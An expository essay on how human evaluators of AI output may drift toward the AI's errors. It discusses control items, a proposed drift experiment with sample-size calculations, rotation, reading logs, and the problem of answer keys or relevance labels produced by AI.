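Controls can repeat only errors that somebody has already found. To find others, an employer could have a second group of evaluators, who normally work on something else, judge a sample of the same outputs each month. Whenever they object to a claim that the regular evaluators accepted, someone would check the source. Most people have read some AI text, but it should be enough that the second group hasn't read this model's output on this subject.

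The two groups could also take the same controls. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Share of errors caught | The AI's own errors | Similar errors it hasn't made |
|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluators, after six months | 65% | 82% |
| Evaluators who haven't read its output | 78% | 80% |

The regular evaluators are 2 points better on errors the AI hasn't made, perhaps because they have had more practice, and 13 points worse on errors it has made. The 15-point gap between these two differences is the best estimate of the effect of exposure to the AI. Comparing overall scores would mix that effect with the effect of experience. The estimate is more trustworthy if the employer assigns people to the groups at random, since people who stay in a job for six months may differ from those who leave.

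Standards of quality need a different control, because there is no single right answer about what makes a good essay. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated the same control idea in two waves of a study, along with ideas from an AI. The researchers subtracted each person's change on the control from their later ratings of the AI's ideas. If an evaluator now gives an old essay 7 instead of 6, a one-point rise in her scores for the AI's new essays doesn't mean the AI has improved. The subtraction doesn't show whether her new standard is better or worse than the old one.

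*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing a set of test cases when a project starts and regularly retesting annotators on it. In its example, agreement with a human consensus falls from 0.61 in August to 0.53 in November (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which triggers a warning. The advice is for AI annotators, which can judge the same cases repeatedly without remembering them. People may remember their earlier scores, so they would need several sets of similar difficulty.

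### A study that would test drift directly

An employer's records could suggest drift, but an experiment would give a much clearer answer. Researchers could use reports from an invented insurance company, so that they could plant errors without misleading anyone about something important. Evaluators would first study the reports, and the experiment would then run as follows.

| Week | What each evaluator does | What it measures |
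|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers open questions about 60 facts, without AI | What she knows |
| 2 | Judges AI summaries that contain wrong claims about 20 of the facts, right claims about another 20, and nothing about the rest | Which wrong claims she accepts |
| 6 | Answers the questions again without AI, and says where she remembers each answer from | Whether her knowledge has changed |
| 6, a day later | Judges new summaries with errors about facts from all three groups, mixed with correct claims | Whether she misses more errors |

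For each participant, the software would choose at random which facts the AI gets wrong, gets right or leaves out. Nobody would correct the errors until the end, when every participant would get the right answers.

Among facts the evaluator knew at the start, the main comparison is between those the AI got wrong and those it left out. Comparing facts the AI got wrong with facts it got right would exaggerate drift, because reading a correct claim refreshes the evaluator's memory of it. In the last step, the new summaries should repeat the AI's errors about the facts it got wrong and include equally plausible errors about the facts it left out.

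If evaluators' knowledge drifts, they should give the AI's wrong answers more often in week 6 and miss those errors more often a day later. If they only defer to the AI, they should answer the questions normally but still approve the false claims. Half of the participants should skip the week 6 questions, since recalling the facts could change how well people spot errors the next day.

The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Brown's experiment with invented misspellings, for instance, found error rates of 17.8% with them and 7.8% without. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each group of facts is:

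*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.178 and *p*₂ = 0.078, this comes to about 171. If four weeks of forgetting reduced the difference from 10 percentage points to 5, the study would need about 576.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers from the same person tend to be correlated. A standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers from each person in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If evaluators know half of the facts at the start, leaving 10 usable facts per group, and *ρ* is 0.1, the 171 answers become 325, which requires about 33 people. This estimate is probably cautious, because each person contributes to all the groups and some of the differences between people cancel out.

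The error-detection task needs many more people. Evaluators miss some errors even about facts they know, say 30%. If drift affects a tenth of the facts and evaluators miss every error about those, the share they miss rises only to 37%. Detecting that increase takes about 710 answers in each group, or roughly 135 people after the same correction. That is not many more than the 106 freelancers whom Recchia and colleagues employed for several weeks.

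### Fixed references, rotation and logs

While the question remains open, the simplest precaution an employer can take is to have evaluators compare output with something written beforehand, such as the source document or an agreed list of facts. A written figure stays the same even if an evaluator's memory of it changes, and most people in the study by Beck and colleagues caught wrong digits when they had the table in front of them. Checking takes time, which could be short for one figure and very long for forty summaries.

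Written criteria are less stable. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and ordinary users added to and refined their existing criteria after seeing AI outputs. They also paid less attention to some of their original themes, possibly because the outputs had narrowed their focus. *Who Validates the Validators?* warns that people may need to rethink their criteria and regrade whenever the model or its instructions change. It would be sensible to let evaluators revise their criteria but require a reason for dropping one, since a criterion that no output ever meets well could easily disappear from the list.

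Rotation limits exposure by moving people between tasks. No experiment here tested it in evaluators, but the earlier model of monthly drift and recovery gives a rough idea of its value. With 10% drift and 10% recovery, an evaluator who works with the AI every month eventually catches 20 of its 50 errors. If she works with it every other month, she catches about 26 by the end of each working month. With 30% recovery, she catches 30 on the monthly schedule and 33 on the alternating one. With no recovery, rotation only delays the loss.

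These gains are modest for a measure that requires twice as many trained evaluators. Rotation also gives people less time to learn a model's habits, and knowing those habits can help them find its faults. Moving someone to a different AI may not count as a rest, because Spiro found that three leading models made similar forecasting errors. Rotation seems most worthwhile where evaluators have to work from memory and the same errors recur.

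Labels that mark text as AI-generated are easy to add, but in the experiments described earlier they did little to reduce the text's influence. A log of what each evaluator read is more useful. If the company discovers in March that the model has been inventing storms since January, it can use the log to find who read those summaries and send them a specific correction, even if they have forgotten where they got the storm explanation.

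Such records have to begin when the AI produces the text. Zindulka and colleagues cite research in which people did little better than chance at telling whether an AI had written something, so nobody can reliably add the labels later. They also describe HaLLMark, a tool that records a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions. A version for evaluators would need to record what they read as well as what they used, and the employer would have to decide who may see such a detailed record.

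Evaluators can also write the right answer beside each claim they reject, which makes the correction more effective but takes longer. A team can share this work by keeping one list of the model's errors, so that only the first person to find each error has to look up the answer. The same list supplies the control items. Evaluators must not read it just before a test, because they will then do better on the controls than on errors nobody has listed.

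### References made with AI

Most of these safeguards depend on a reference that the AI hasn't influenced, which is becoming harder to guarantee. A branch manager may have used the same model to write the report that the analyst treats as the original. If the model put 14% in both the report and the summary, comparing them won't reveal the error.

A faulty answer key does more harm, because evaluators lose marks for being right. Suppose an employer uses the AI's own answers as the key for all 1,000 facts in the earlier example. Before drift, the evaluator rejects 40 of the AI's errors and each rejection is marked wrong, so she scores 96.0%. After drift, she rejects only 36 and scores 96.4%. Her employer would see a small improvement and might use her as an example for other evaluators.

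*Auto-Features* (2026), which presents a collection of car adverts labelled with the features they mention, used a language model's labels to check the 44 people who made its reference labels. It removed two annotators who agreed poorly with the model and replaced their 30 records with the model's own. The decision was probably right, since a manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the task, and their records were a tiny share of the 5,440 in total. Without that review, the same procedure could remove someone for noticing the model's mistakes. Replacing people's labels with the model's also raises the measured agreement between people and the model, here from 0.687 to 0.693.

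In search engine research, the effect of AI-made references can be much larger. Dietz and colleagues report that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to judge the relevance of Bing search results. They also used an AI judge called Umbrela to reorder the search results of systems from a 2024 research competition. The reordering improved the results by human standards. But when Umbrela also graded them, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human judges' labels. Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before the reordering.

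It is unclear how common AI-made references are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that the data used to refine language models already mixes annotations from people and AI, but does not estimate the proportions. The other examples come from particular projects that disclosed what they did. People who use AI against the rules, like the OpenAI contractors who lost their jobs over it, don't announce it, so published descriptions probably understate the practice. A proper estimate would require auditing a random sample of reference sets to trace who or what produced each label.

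Some projects make such an audit easier. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long everyday events last, has one set of labels from crowdworkers and another from four language models. As long as the two sets stay separate, later researchers can see where they differ. Separate labels don't guarantee that the crowdworkers worked without AI. Crowdworkers needed a good approval record and had to spend at least five seconds on each task, but someone pasting in a chatbot's answer could meet both conditions.

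Rhead and colleagues found no formal record of exactly who had set each of the exam boards' definitive marks, and had to assume that this didn't bias their results. An employer of people who evaluate AI has more reason to keep such a record. For each control item, it could store the answer, who supplied it and when, the original evidence, and whether anyone used AI. For the analyst's branch, the best evidence would be the claims records, since a count of the claims doesn't depend on who wrote the report.
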